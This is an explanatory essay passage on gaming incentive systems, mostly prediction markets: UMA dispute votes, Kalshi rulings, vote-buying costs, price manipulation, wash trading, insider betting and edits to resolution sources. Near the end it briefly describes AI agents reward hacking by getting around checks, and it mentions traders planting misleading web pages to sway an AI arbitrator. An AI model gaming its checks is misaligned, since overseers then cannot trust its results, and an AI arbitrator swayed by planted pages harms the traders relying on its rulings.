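Members of a team that shares a prize have little reason to sabotage each other, but all of them profit if one cheats. In a team of five that splits $10,000 equally, a member whose cheating raises the team's chance of winning by ten percentage points gains $200 on average, and the other four gain $800 between them. Banning the whole team gives the others a reason to stop any cheating they know about. At BYUCTF, most of the banned teams had only one offender, and sylvie.fyi reports that some offenders at RITSEC had lied to their teammates.

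UCSD spread the rewards more widely. According to Federal News Radio, it promised that if the team won, it would pay $1 for each piece a person placed correctly, 50 cents to whoever had recruited that person and 25 cents to the recruiter's recruiter. This gave participants a reason to bring in friends and protect the puzzle. It also gave them a reason to recruit themselves, since someone with three accounts in a chain could earn $1.75 for a piece instead of $1. Dropping the payments to recruiters would have removed that incentive, but those payments had helped the team attract 3,500 people in a week.

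## Prediction markets: who decides what happened

On Threadless, designers rated their rivals' designs. The prediction market Polymarket has a similar conflict of interest, because the people who vote on disputed outcomes may also have bet on them. Their vote decides who gets paid, and there is no hidden answer file to check it against.

### From a proposal to a vote on Polymarket

Polymarket's questions come with rules that name a source, an end date and the treatment of some unusual cases. For most questions, Polymarket leaves the decision to UMA, a crypto project whose token holders settle disputed facts. Polymarket describes these steps:

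1. Anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750.
2. Others have two hours to challenge the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the answer becomes final, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
3. A first challenge starts a new round, with a new proposal and another two-hour window.
4. A second challenge sends the question to a vote. After one or two days of debate on the chat service Discord, UMA token holders vote for about two days.

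A disputed question takes four to six days to settle. Voters lock up tokens as security, called a stake, and those with more tokens get more votes. Shepstone (2026), in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, explains that votes stay secret until voting ends and that people who vote against the majority can lose some of their stake. The idea is that voters who can't see each other's choices will expect everyone else to report the truth, and so will report it too.

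According to an earlier version of Polymarket's documentation, the winner of a challenge gets their own bond back plus half of the loser's. With $750 bonds, a challenger gains $375 if right and loses $750 if wrong, so someone with no bet on the question should challenge only if they are more than two-thirds sure of winning. A small trader may not have $750 to spare, but someone else who spots the mistake within two hours can profit by challenging it.

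Challenges are rare. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 of them against 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. After a first challenge, the median wait for the next proposal was between 5 and 48 minutes, depending on the version of Polymarket's software.

Some questions never go to UMA. Polymarket uses an automatic data feed to settle bets on whether a price will go up or down, and its own staff decide outcomes on its US exchange.

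### Kalshi's staff decide

Kalshi's contracts also name a source, such as a sports league or the National Weather Service. But Kalshi determines the outcome itself, which takes from one hour to more than twelve, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*. Traders can ask it to settle a market, but they have no formal way to appeal. In one set of contract terms, Kalshi reserves the right to start an outcome review "at its sole discretion," and a committee of its board can make the final decision.

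Nobody can buy votes in this system, but traders depend on Kalshi to correct its own mistakes. In January 2026, it misgraded several markets on how many games American football teams would win. People who had bet that the San Francisco 49ers would win more than 10.5 games got only their stakes back, although the team had won 12. Shepstone reports that Kalshi paid them in full after a journalist's coverage drew more than a million views.

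An exchange that earns fees whichever side wins has less reason to rule unfairly than a bug bounty sponsor, who keeps the reward money by rejecting a report. But the exchange may also have little reason to spend time on a complaint from a few traders, unless they can attract publicity.

### Zelensky's suit

In 2025, Polymarket asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. Traders bought and sold about $240 million of contracts on the question. Zelensky had mostly worn military-style clothes since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. "Yes" would win if someone photographed or filmed him in a suit between May 22 and June 30. The rules named a consensus of credible reporting as the source for the outcome but did not define a suit.

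In late June, Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some news outlets called the outfit a suit. Traders who had bet on "Yes" argued that this settled the question, since the rules relied on press reports. The other side replied that the press had not reached a consensus, and that the outfit had no tie and was not a traditional matching set. They also pointed to a dispute in May in which a similar outfit had not counted as a suit.

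People proposed and challenged both "Yes" and "No," so the question went to a vote, and the token holders chose "No." Shepstone describes the result as a reversal of an initial "Yes," though a proposal is not final while people can still challenge it. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that angry traders complained that a few large holders had too much power and had made a subjective decision. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

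The May precedent was a fair reason to vote "No," because traders who knew about it had presumably relied on it. But someone who read only the new market's rules would not have known about it. Press reports were also a poor test. A journalist who writes "suit" in a story about a summit is not thinking about whether the jacket matches the trousers, and the rules did not specify how many outlets make a consensus. Because "No" won by default, any doubt about whether there was a consensus favored "No."

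Vague wording also makes corruption harder to detect. Both answers were defensible, so a voter with a large bet on "No" could cast the same vote as an honest voter and give the same reasons.

Similar disputes arise over more serious events. In June 2026, a $345 million market on a peace deal with Iran stalled because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

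### A minerals deal that did not exist

In March 2025, Polymarket traders were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this market as an example of a failure that clear public evidence did not prevent. The market had about $7 million in trading. Someone proposed "Yes" too early and someone else challenged it, but the UMA vote still ended in "Yes" when no agreement existed. The two governments signed a deal on April 30, a month after the deadline.

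One token holder cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, an estimated 25% of the vote. Polymarket called the episode "unprecedented" but gave no refunds, so people who had correctly bet on "No" lost their money.

The large holder had a quarter of the vote, but UMA's threshold is 65%, so at least 40 percentage points must have come from other voters. Some of them may have misread the evidence, and others may have expected the large holder to win and voted the same way to avoid a penalty. The penalty for disagreeing with the majority encourages honesty when voters expect each other to be honest, but it can punish an honest voter who expects everyone else to follow a large holder.

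### What it costs to buy a wrong answer

Suppose "Yes" has clearly lost, and "Yes" shares trade at 5 cents. A trader buys 2 million of them for $100,000. If voters wrongly choose "Yes", each share pays $1, and the trader gains $1.9 million. The trader can vote with their own tokens or offer part of the gain to other voters. To make the attack unprofitable, the people who vote for the wrong answer must together lose more than $1.9 million.

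Liu and colleagues turn this into a condition on the stake behind each vote. If *W* is the total stake taking part, α the share needed to win and π the most an attacker could gain, an attack cannot make a profit when

$$\alpha W \ge \pi$$

With UMA's threshold of 65%, the total stake must be at least $1.9 million divided by 0.65, or about $2.9 million. At exactly that amount, the attackers would break even.

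This assumes that corrupt voters lose their stake, but UMA treats the majority's answer as correct, so attackers who win pay no penalty. They lose money only if the attack damages confidence in UMA and the price of its token falls. If they own $10 million of tokens, the price has to fall by 19% to cancel a gain of $1.9 million. Honest token holders suffer the same percentage loss, and none of that money goes to the traders who lost their bets.

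An attack can also be profitable with a low chance of success. Ignoring bribes and penalties, a trader who buys shares at 5 cents breaks even if one attempt in 20 succeeds, because a successful attempt pays 20 times the price.

Shepstone estimated that buying 51% of UMA's tokens would cost about $22 million in early 2026, while Polymarket held about $330 million of its users' money. The comparison is alarming but rough, because an attacker could not win the whole $330 million in one vote, and trying to buy half of all tokens would drive up the price. But many holders do not vote, so an attacker may need far fewer tokens. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covers a lawsuit that also alleges Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

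Liu and colleagues made a more careful comparison, market by market, using open interest (the value of all bets still awaiting a result) as an upper estimate of what an attacker could gain. In 24 of 3,029 challenged markets, less than 1%, so much money was at stake that the possible gain exceeded the cost of the tokens needed to control the vote, even if every staked token were used to vote.

### A second check on the voters

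Liu and colleagues propose a protocol that would make corrupt voters pay even when they win. As on Polymarket, anyone could propose an answer by posting a bond, and the answer would stand if nobody challenged it. After a challenge, the protocol would estimate how much an attacker could gain, calculate the stake needed and offer a reward to attract voters. It would hold the vote only if voters committed enough stake. It would also count each voter's stake across markets, because a voter with $1 million cannot safely back two markets that need $600,000 each.

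The winners would be paid as soon as the vote was decided, but the voters' stake would stay locked for a review period. During that time, anyone could post a bond and appeal to a trusted second tier of reviewers. If the reviewers found the vote clearly wrong, the voters responsible would lose their stake, and the money would compensate the traders they had harmed. The original payout would stand, since the winners might already have withdrawn it.

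To see what this would cost, Liu and colleagues assumed that checking the evidence costs a voter an average of 20 cents with AI, $1 for five minutes of human work or $4 for 20 minutes. At each cost, they simulated each of the 3,029 challenged markets 1,000 times, using the actual stakes of UMA voters, and calculated the smallest reward that would attract enough stake. Of the markets with enough stake available (all but 24), 99% needed a reward of no more than about $20 with AI, $120 with five minutes of human work or $480 with 20 minutes. A single lost $750 bond would cover any of these rewards.

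The rewards are low partly because the protocol often needs only one or a few large voters. That saves money but gives a few people control of the vote, as in the minerals market, so safety depends almost entirely on the second tier.

Liu and colleagues assume that someone appeals every corrupt result and that the reviewers always decide correctly. If corrupt voters have only an 80% chance of losing their stake, the total stake in the earlier example has to rise from $2.9 million to about $3.7 million. Bribing or deceiving the reviewers would also defeat the protocol. The reviewers' advantage over an operator like Kalshi is that they would handle only a few cases, so they could spend more time on each.

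The protocol would probably have helped in the minerals market, where reviewers could check whether an agreement existed. It would not have helped in the suit market, and Liu and colleagues exclude such cases from their model. If reviewers took money from everyone who disagreed with them about the suit, honest people would have good reason not to vote on vague questions.

Most challenges are simpler than either case. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 by their result:

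| Result of the vote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too early to answer | 1,792 | 53.9% |
| Yes | 823 | 24.8% |
| No | 640 | 19.3% |
| Unknown | 68 | 2.0% |

More than half of the votes therefore came from proposals made before the rules allowed an answer. The reward for proposing probably doesn't explain many of these early proposals. If the reward were $5, risking a $750 bond would be profitable only for someone who was right more than 99% of the time. Some proposers may have misread the end date, and others may have owned winning shares and wanted their money sooner.

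Polymarket could prevent many of these disputes by refusing proposals before a fixed time, though this would not work for questions that an event can settle at any moment. Nechepurenko describes another option in newer UMA software, which lets a market accept proposals only from approved accounts. That should reduce careless mistakes, but it would also give whoever approves the accounts more influence over the process.

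### Did Cardi B perform?

In February 2026, the rapper Cardi B appeared in Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show. She danced and seemed to mouth the words, but viewers could not tell whether she was singing. Kalshi had a market on who would perform, with more than $47.3 million bet across all performers.

Next Event Horizon's *Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?* shows that Kalshi's rules listed dancing as a way of performing but further down excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments." Kalshi halted trading and, citing ambiguity, settled the contracts at their last price, paying "Yes" holders 26 cents per contract and "No" holders 74 cents.

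One trader complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator, after receiving $1,300 instead of $5,000. Kalshi told CBS News that "the rules were clear" and that only Cardi B's singing was in doubt (*Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets*). This is hard to accept, because if dancing was enough, as the first rule suggested, it didn't matter whether she sang.

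Kalshi paid holders of "Yes" contracts the last price, 26 cents, so someone who had paid 60 cents lost 34 cents and someone who had paid 10 cents made 16. *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Kalshi returned all the money, but these payouts were not refunds.

Under Polymarket's shorter rule, the outcome depended on whether Cardi B performed "live and in person," with the broadcast and credible reporting as sources. Someone challenged the proposed "Yes," but the market still resolved to "Yes," and holders received the full $1. Kalshi's extra detail made things worse because two of the details conflicted. Short rules are not safer in general, though, since the rule about Zelensky's suit was also short.

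### The same question in different words

Two contracts about the same event can pay out differently on different platforms, though traders often assume they are the same bet. Buying a "Yes" contract for 40 cents on Kalshi and a "No" contract for 55 cents on Polymarket costs 95 cents and seems to guarantee $1. In the Cardi B market, this pair would have paid 26 cents on Kalshi and nothing on Polymarket, a loss of 69 cents.

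*Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) compared more than 100,000 events on ten platforms from 2018 to 2025. About 6% appeared on more than one platform at the same time. Even when two contracts meant the same thing, their prices differed by an average of 2% to 4% after allowing for trading costs.

Other contracts looked the same but had different rules. For bets on the highest temperature in New York, Kalshi used the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used the one at LaGuardia Airport. Both rules were clear, and both platforms could settle correctly with different answers.

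Gebele and Matthes attribute the price gaps mainly to practical obstacles, such as having to keep money on both platforms until the result. They assume that each platform follows its stated rules and eventually settles any dispute. But part of the gap may compensate traders for the risk that the platforms disagree about the result. A trader who buys a pair for 97 cents only breaks even on average if there is a 3% chance that both halves lose. The gap is therefore weaker evidence of an inefficient market than it first appears.

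### Language models as arbitrators

An AI model could read the rules, search for evidence and answer within minutes, and it would have no bets of its own. Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had since reached a result. They told each model to use only information from before the decision, asked it three times and took the majority answer.

DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the official result in 89.6% of the markets, the highest rate of any model, and GPT-4o's search version had the lowest rate, at 71.4%. The better models were also consistent. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96% of the markets, compared with 64% for the standard version of GPT-4o.

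These figures measure agreement with UMA's system, not accuracy, so a model that correctly answered "No" in the minerals market would lose a point. The markets were also not all hard. Wen and colleagues describe a typical history as a challenge followed by a second proposal that nobody disputed, so many of the 259 markets may never have needed a vote. If 70% of the answers were "No," a program that always answered "No" would score almost as well as the weakest model.

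The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably be more accurate about the facts. But a more capable model still cannot determine what "suit" meant if the rules didn't define it. A trader could also try to manipulate an AI arbitrator by publishing misleading web pages for it to find. The safest use at present is probably to have several models generate arguments for each side, for human judges who can then check the sources.

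Wen and colleagues also asked four models to predict from the rules which markets people would dispute. Half of the test markets had been disputed, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The best model was right 57% of the time, and GPT-4o 40%. Wen and colleagues concluded that disputes depend more on confusing events than on unclear wording.

That conclusion goes too far. If more than half of disputes come from early proposals, as in the votes Liu and colleagues counted, the wording will not predict most of them. The models might still have identified "suit" as vague. A better test would exclude early proposals and measure only how well the models predict which rules people later interpret differently.

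### Naming sources and unusual cases in advance

Naming one source works well when that source publishes exactly what the contract is about, as with a bet on the temperature in Central Park. A contract that depends on "a consensus of credible reporting" is easier to dispute, because someone has to decide which outlets are credible and how many must agree. The rules should also cover what happens if a source publishes late, makes a correction or publishes nothing.

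Market rules also need to be clear about timing. Liu and colleagues mention a market on whether the company Strategy would sell Bitcoin by a deadline. Strategy made a sale in time but announced it afterward, and traders disagreed over whether the sale counted. A sentence in the rules on whether the sale also had to be announced by the deadline could have settled this.

Questions that depend on motives are harder to fix. In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Polymarket ruled that this was not an invasion because its contract required military operations "intended to establish control" over territory. A rule about whether troops still held a city after a week would have been easier to check, though it might not have captured what traders cared about.

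Worked examples help with words like these. Before opening the suit market, Polymarket could have published photographs of five outfits and marked which ones counted. It could also have asked ten people to apply the draft rule to each photograph, then rewritten the rule wherever they disagreed. This would take an hour or two, which is little time for a market that might attract millions of dollars but too much to spend on every small one.

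Examples and exceptions help only if traders see them. In February 2026, Kalshi had a market on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of office by a certain date. After reports of his death, many people expected "Yes" to pay $1. But the contract excluded death, and Kalshi settled it at the last price before he died. DL News reported that the chief executive apologized to users but defended the exception. According to a lawsuit described in *Kalshi Refused to Honor Certain Prediction Contracts with 'Death Carveout'*, Kalshi admitted in an email that many users had not fully understood the rules.

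Kalshi soon wrote the exception into its general rulebook, as DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports. This helps Kalshi treat future markets more consistently, but few people read a rulebook before placing a bet. More bettors would have seen the exception if the market's title had included "other than by death".

### Clarifying the rules after people have bet

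Polymarket can add context to a question while people are trading. Its policy forbids clarifications that change the question's fundamental intent, but traders may disagree about what that intent was if the rule is vague. If a clarification cuts the price of a "Yes" contract from 60 cents to 10 cents, someone who owns 10,000 of them loses $5,000, even though no new event has occurred.

Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications. Of those that could be matched to a round of proposals, 83% came after Polymarket had set up the question but before anyone had proposed an answer. Clarifying at that stage is better than waiting for a dispute, but people may already have bet.

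Clarifications also give Polymarket more power than its voting system suggests. Shepstone cites an analysis that found UMA's voters had never overturned a clarification. In 2025, Donald Trump mentioned China at a crypto summit, and Polymarket then declared that the remark did not count for one of its markets. When a clarification would move the price a lot, closing the old market and opening a new one with the better rule would be fairer.

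### Refunds, split payouts and panels

A platform that closes a market early must decide what to pay traders. Returning everyone's original stake is difficult because contracts change hands. If Ann buys a contract for 20 cents and sells it to Ben for 60, the platform can refund Ben's 60 cents only by recovering Ann's 40-cent profit or paying the difference itself.

UMA's voters can also choose an even split, which pays 50 cents to each side. This is reasonable when the two sides have equally good arguments, but it gives people with nearly worthless contracts a reason to create confusion. The trader who bought 2 million shares at 5 cents would gain $900,000 from a split without persuading anyone that "Yes" was right.

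Settling at the last price, as Kalshi did, gives that trader much less. But traders who expect this have a reason to push the price just before trading stops. A trader holding 5,000 contracts gains $50 for each extra cent. An average price over several hours before the disputed event would be harder to move, though it would not reflect any real news that arrived in that time.

For the hardest questions, a panel of independent experts could hear both sides and publish its reasons, somewhat like the outside arbitrators that Immunefi offers in bug bounty disputes. The cost seems manageable. Liu and colleagues counted votes in 1,531 cases, not including the early proposals. At $1,000 per case, a panel could have decided all of them for about $1.5 million, and it would need to hear only those that somebody appealed.

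A panel would still have to choose a meaning for "suit," and half of the traders might be angry with its choice. But it could bar its members from betting, which UMA cannot reliably do because its voting is anonymous. It could also publish its rulings in one place and attach the relevant ones to each new market, so that traders would know what had counted in earlier markets.

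## Prediction markets: trading on, or causing, the outcome

Traders can also game a prediction market that resolves correctly. Some push the price to mislead people who read it as a forecast, and others trade with themselves to make a market look busy. Some bet using secret information, and a few change the event they have bet on or the source that reports it. Challenging the resolution, as traders do after a corrupt vote, wouldn't help in these cases because the answer is correct under the rules.

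### Pushing the price

Someone who manipulates a market price usually expects to lose money on the bet and gain something elsewhere. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports that politicians have bet on themselves to look like likely winners. The audience for a false price has also grown. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) notes that Dow Jones plans to show Polymarket's odds in publications such as *The Wall Street Journal*, and that an article in a US Army bulletin proposed using such odds as early signs of security threats.

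*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that manipulators can make prices more accurate. Suppose a candidate's supporter pushes the price of a contract worth 50 cents up to 60 cents. Anyone who knows the real odds can sell at 60 cents and expect to gain 10 cents per contract. This makes it more profitable to find out the real odds, so more people investigate, and their trades can also correct errors the supporter didn't cause.

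Hanson and Oprea adapted a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In its simplest version, one trader knows what a contract is worth and trades alongside people whose orders carry no information. The informed trader's expected profit is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma_v\,\sigma_u$$

where σ*ᵥ* measures how uncertain everyone else is about the contract's value and σ*ᵤ* how unpredictable the uninformed orders are. If a manipulator doubles σ*ᵤ*, the informed trader bets twice as much and earns twice as much, and the price ends up exactly as accurate as before. Any improvement comes from the extra research that the higher profit pays for.

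The argument assumes that other traders know a manipulator may be present and are right, on average, about which price the manipulator wants. They can then allow for the expected push, so only the unpredictable part remains. An earlier version, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), also assumes that traders care only about average profit, not risk, and can learn more by making more effort. Even under these assumptions, a manipulator who buys more than anyone expected raises the price. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Hanson's blog, explains that the claim is about accuracy on average, before anyone knows what the manipulator will do.

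Some attempts at manipulation have failed quickly. In a 1998 study, the economist Colin Camerer bet on random horses at racetracks and canceled the bets about 12 minutes later. The bets' effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Historical cases, such as an attempt to move a market on Berlin's 1999 state election, are harder to interpret because nobody knows what the price would otherwise have been.

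Rasooly and Rozzi avoided that problem by randomly choosing which prices to move. They used 817 markets on Manifold, where users could turn play money into charitable donations. In some markets they bought "Yes" until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in others they bought "No" until it fell by 5, and they left the rest alone. This opened a 10-point gap between the first two groups. The gap would have closed if other traders had fully corrected the prices, but it was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

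The markets were tiny, averaging 27 traders, and Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. A trader who knew that the price in one of these markets should be 50% instead of 55% would have expected to gain about 10 cents by correcting it. Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on the reward for correcting errors, so it is not surprising that few traders did so. After a week, traders had undone 33% of the change in markets with more traders than average, compared with 17% in the others.

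A follow-up on 110 markets that paid real money also found that the changes faded but did not disappear within six days. The largest trade cost $175, so the follow-up is weak evidence about markets worth millions. A bigger market offers more profit for correcting an error, but Rasooly and Rozzi point out that reversing an expensive attempt to move the price also takes more money, and other traders may think that whoever spent so much knows something they don't.

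In laboratory markets, well-funded manipulators who cared only about misleading forecasters have sometimes succeeded. Suspicion of manipulation can also do harm. In the experiments in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers who suspected manipulation relied less on the price and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating it.

### Trading with oneself

Wash trading means buying and selling without changing one's overall position, to make trading volume look higher. Suppose one person owns two Polymarket accounts and sells $1,000 of contracts back and forth between them 100 times. The site records $100,000 of trading, although the person has gained and lost nothing.

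*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a Columbia University study first released in November 2025, estimated how much wash trading happens on Polymarket. Every trade there appears on a public blockchain, but the account owners are anonymous. Looking for two accounts that trade back and forth would miss a wash trader who passes contracts through dozens of accounts. Looking for accounts that quickly sell whatever they buy would also catch honest market makers, who earn money by always offering to buy and sell.

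The researchers relied on the fact that wash traders mostly trade with each other. Each account starts with a score between 0 and 1 for how consistently it closes its positions. The program then repeatedly replaces the score with

$$\text{new score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{starting score} + \text{average score of trading partners})$$

until the scores stop changing, giving more weight to partners with whom the account trades more. Two accounts that close every position and trade only with each other stay at 1. A market maker might start at 0.9, but if its customers have an average score of 0.1, its own score falls to 0.5. The program counts a trade as likely wash trading when both accounts score above a threshold.

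By this method, nearly 25% of all Polymarket volume up to October 2025 was probably wash trading. The weekly share peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and returned to about 20% in early October. The estimated share of all volume was 45% in sports markets and 17% in election markets.

Nobody has a list of real wash trades to check these estimates against, as the researchers stressed to Fortune (2025). They did find other signs of common ownership, such as shared display names and direct payments between accounts, in clusters of up to tens of thousands of accounts. Fan and colleagues later applied the method to the geopolitical markets they were studying and flagged 13.8% of the contracts traded.

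The likely motive was the prospect of free tokens. Crypto companies often give these to early users in proportion to their past activity, and many people expected Polymarket to do the same. In October 2025 it confirmed that it would. Past trading volume would then be the success criterion, used as a proxy for real interest in the site. Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time and did not check identities, so one person could cheaply pose as thousands of users.

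Even a small fee would discourage wash trading. At 0.1%, the 100 trades between two accounts would cost $100, so they would be worthwhile only if the person expected more than that in tokens. Polymarket could also exclude likely wash trades when it distributes tokens, as Sirolly and colleagues recommend. But announcing the exact method in advance would help people avoid detection, and the method could wrongly exclude an honest market maker from a reward.

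False volume also affects people who never trade. Many readers trust a price more when many people seem to have set it, and Polymarket's home page ranked markets by 24-hour trading volume. A wash trader could therefore draw attention to a market whose price only a few people had set.

### Betting on secrets

In April 2026, the US government charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier who took part in the January raid that captured Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro, with using classified information to bet on the raid. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* puts his gains at more than $400,000. He pleaded not guilty (PBS NewsHour, *U.S. soldier pleads not guilty to using Maduro raid intel*, 2026), and his trial was due to open on December 7 (Cohen, *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster*, 2026).

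Fortune (2026) reports that one contract in the case was on whether the United States would invade Venezuela by January 31. Polymarket did not count the raid as an invasion, so even someone who knew the plan could have lost money because of the contract's wording.

Polymarket told Fortune that it had identified the trader and referred the case to the Justice Department, and it called the arrest "proof the system works." The system did help identify a suspect, but news reports had pointed out the unusual bets within days of the raid. The arrest came more than three months later, after the market had paid out.

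Other suspicious bets are harder to trace. Before the US strike on Iran on February 28, six new accounts reportedly made about $1.2 million, mostly on a contract for a strike by that date. Fan and colleagues found that the contract had cost 20 cents a week earlier. New accounts and good timing justify an investigation, but some of the many people who bet on a war will win by luck. In September, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) described a case involving a more ordinary business secret.

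### Should insiders be allowed to bet?

Defenders of insider trading argue that a prediction market exists to collect information, and that insiders have the best information. On this view, a company that wants to know whether a project will be late should want its engineers to bet. Critics reply that nobody else will bet against people who already know the answer.

Both effects appear in a simple calculation. Suppose an event has a 20% chance, and some traders know whether it will happen while the rest buy or sell "Yes" at random. A market maker loses to the insiders and has to recover the money from everyone else. If a share *i* of traders are insiders, the price at which the market maker breaks even when selling "Yes" is the chance of the event given that someone wants to buy:

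$$\frac{0.2\,(1+i)}{0.2\,(1+i)+0.8\,(1-i)}$$

With 10% insiders, this is about 23 cents, and a similar calculation puts the market maker's buying price at 17 cents. With 50% insiders, the market maker has to charge 43 cents and can pay only 8. The gap is wide because prices absorb information quickly, with a single purchase raising the estimate from 20% to 43%. But an ordinary trader would have to pay 43 cents for a contract worth 20. Many would leave, which would raise the proportion of insiders and widen the gap again.

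Polymarket prices offer only limited support for the view that insiders make useful forecasts possible. Fan and colleagues looked at 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that happened. One day before the first news report, the price was on the right side of 50% for only 56% of them, compared with all 51 central bank decisions they examined. A small group of large accounts made most of the profit from betting on when events would happen, but following their trades did not improve near-term forecasts beyond what the price already showed. These accounts may still have contributed information, since the price may have already reflected what they knew.

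An insider also profits most by trading quietly just before the event, when the information is least useful to the public. It could still be very useful to the target of a military raid. A sudden jump in the price might warn a president's guards in time to move him, which is a much stronger reason to ban such bets than fairness to other traders.

### What the rules forbid

According to Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026), US insider trading enforcement has depended on whether someone misused confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. A soldier who bets on a secret raid would break this rule, but a trader whose advantage comes from counting military planes from a public road would not.

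The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) relies on Rule 180.1, which it finalized in 2011 and modeled on the rule against fraud in stock trading. *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet* (De Silva, 2026) disputes that the rule reaches this far. Van Dyke's case raises a similar question. *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that prosecutors called the contracts "inherently economic" and therefore swaps, a type of financial contract covered by US commodities law. If the court disagrees, the commodities fraud charge could fail, though the charge of stealing government information presumably doesn't depend on this.

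Registered exchanges have to do much of the policing themselves. Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)* lists watching for manipulation and enforcing rules against abusive trading among their duties. In February 2026, the CFTC publicized two cases in which Kalshi had already imposed penalties, according to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*. One involved a video editor for the YouTuber MrBeast, and the other a candidate for governor of California who had bet on his own race. In June the CFTC proposed a rule on which event contracts exchanges may list, but it won't be binding until the agency publishes a final version.

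The platforms have added their own restrictions. Polymarket published stricter rules against insider trading in March 2026. In June, Kalshi began requiring traders in sensitive markets to verify where they work, according to Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets*. This should stop employees from betting under their own names on their employer's plans, but they could still tip off a friend.

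### Changing the event

Some traders can profit without inside information because they can influence the outcome. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a company whose employees bet on whether a project will finish on time. Each employee chooses how many contracts to hold and how much effort, *m*, to put into changing the result. Effort adds *m* to the log odds and has a cost, *c*(*m*), that rises at an increasing rate. Employees will help the project if they hold more "Yes" than "No" contracts and hinder it if they hold more "No."

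Some of this effort cancels out and is wasted. The rest changes the project's chances, so the company has altered the result by asking for a forecast. In an example with two equally cautious employees, the one whose estimate is closer to 50% puts more effort into changing the outcome, because the same effort has more effect near 50%. An *m* of 0.4 raises a 50% chance to about 60%, but a 10% chance to only 14%. When the market price is below 50%, the optimist therefore puts in more effort.

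The model assumes that everyone can influence the event and knows that the others can too. On a public market, usually only a few people can, and the other traders may not know who they are. Suppose one of them holds *N* "Yes" contracts that pay $1 each, and can raise the chance of "Yes" from π₀ to π₁. If the act costs *c*, and there is a chance *q* of getting caught and losing a further *F*, it pays when

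$$N(\pi_1-\pi_0) > c + qF$$

Suppose a trader can make an outcome more likely through an act that costs $5,000 and carries a 10% chance of a $100,000 penalty, for a total expected cost of $15,000. If the act raises the outcome's probability from 10% to 90%, each contract that pays $1 gains 80 cents on average, so the act is profitable for anyone holding more than 18,750 contracts. At 10 cents each, those contracts cost only $1,875. If the act instead raises the probability from 60% to 90%, each contract gains only 30 cents, and the trader needs more than 50,000 contracts, which cost $30,000. Unlikely outcomes are therefore the most tempting to rig, although buying so many contracts would raise the price.

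Sometimes a person can cause the outcome with almost no effort. In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words that people had bet would come up. There was no sign that Armstrong had bet on them, but anyone who had known about the plan could have made easy money. According to Dechert, the CFTC considers contracts that depend on one or a few people especially easy to manipulate, and registered exchanges may not list contracts that are "readily susceptible to manipulation."

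Altering the source used to resolve a market can be easier than changing the event itself. In November 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by November 15. The result depended on an online map by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The news site 404 Media reported that a Russian advance appeared on the map shortly before the market resolved and disappeared afterward. The institute apologized and confirmed that someone had made an unauthorized edit that night, but it did not give a motive in its statement. The timing makes it likely, but does not prove, that the edit was linked to the bets.

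Polymarket could have made this manipulation much harder by requiring the advance to stay on the map for two or three days, since the institute removed the edit before its staff began the next day's work. Traders would have waited longer for their money, but the edit would have had to go unnoticed at the institute for that long.

Limiting bet sizes can also help. In the $15,000 example, a cap of 10,000 contracts per person would limit the gain to $8,000, so the act would lose money. With a second account, the same person could hold 20,000 contracts and gain $16,000, so the cap works only if the exchange knows who its traders are.

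## AI agents that satisfy the check instead of the task

AI agents sometimes get around a check even when nobody has offered them money or status, the usual motives of people who steal test answers or rig a bet. Researchers call this reward hacking, after the score, or reward, that developers use to train a model. The term covers both gaming and cheating.

### One freelance job and three checks

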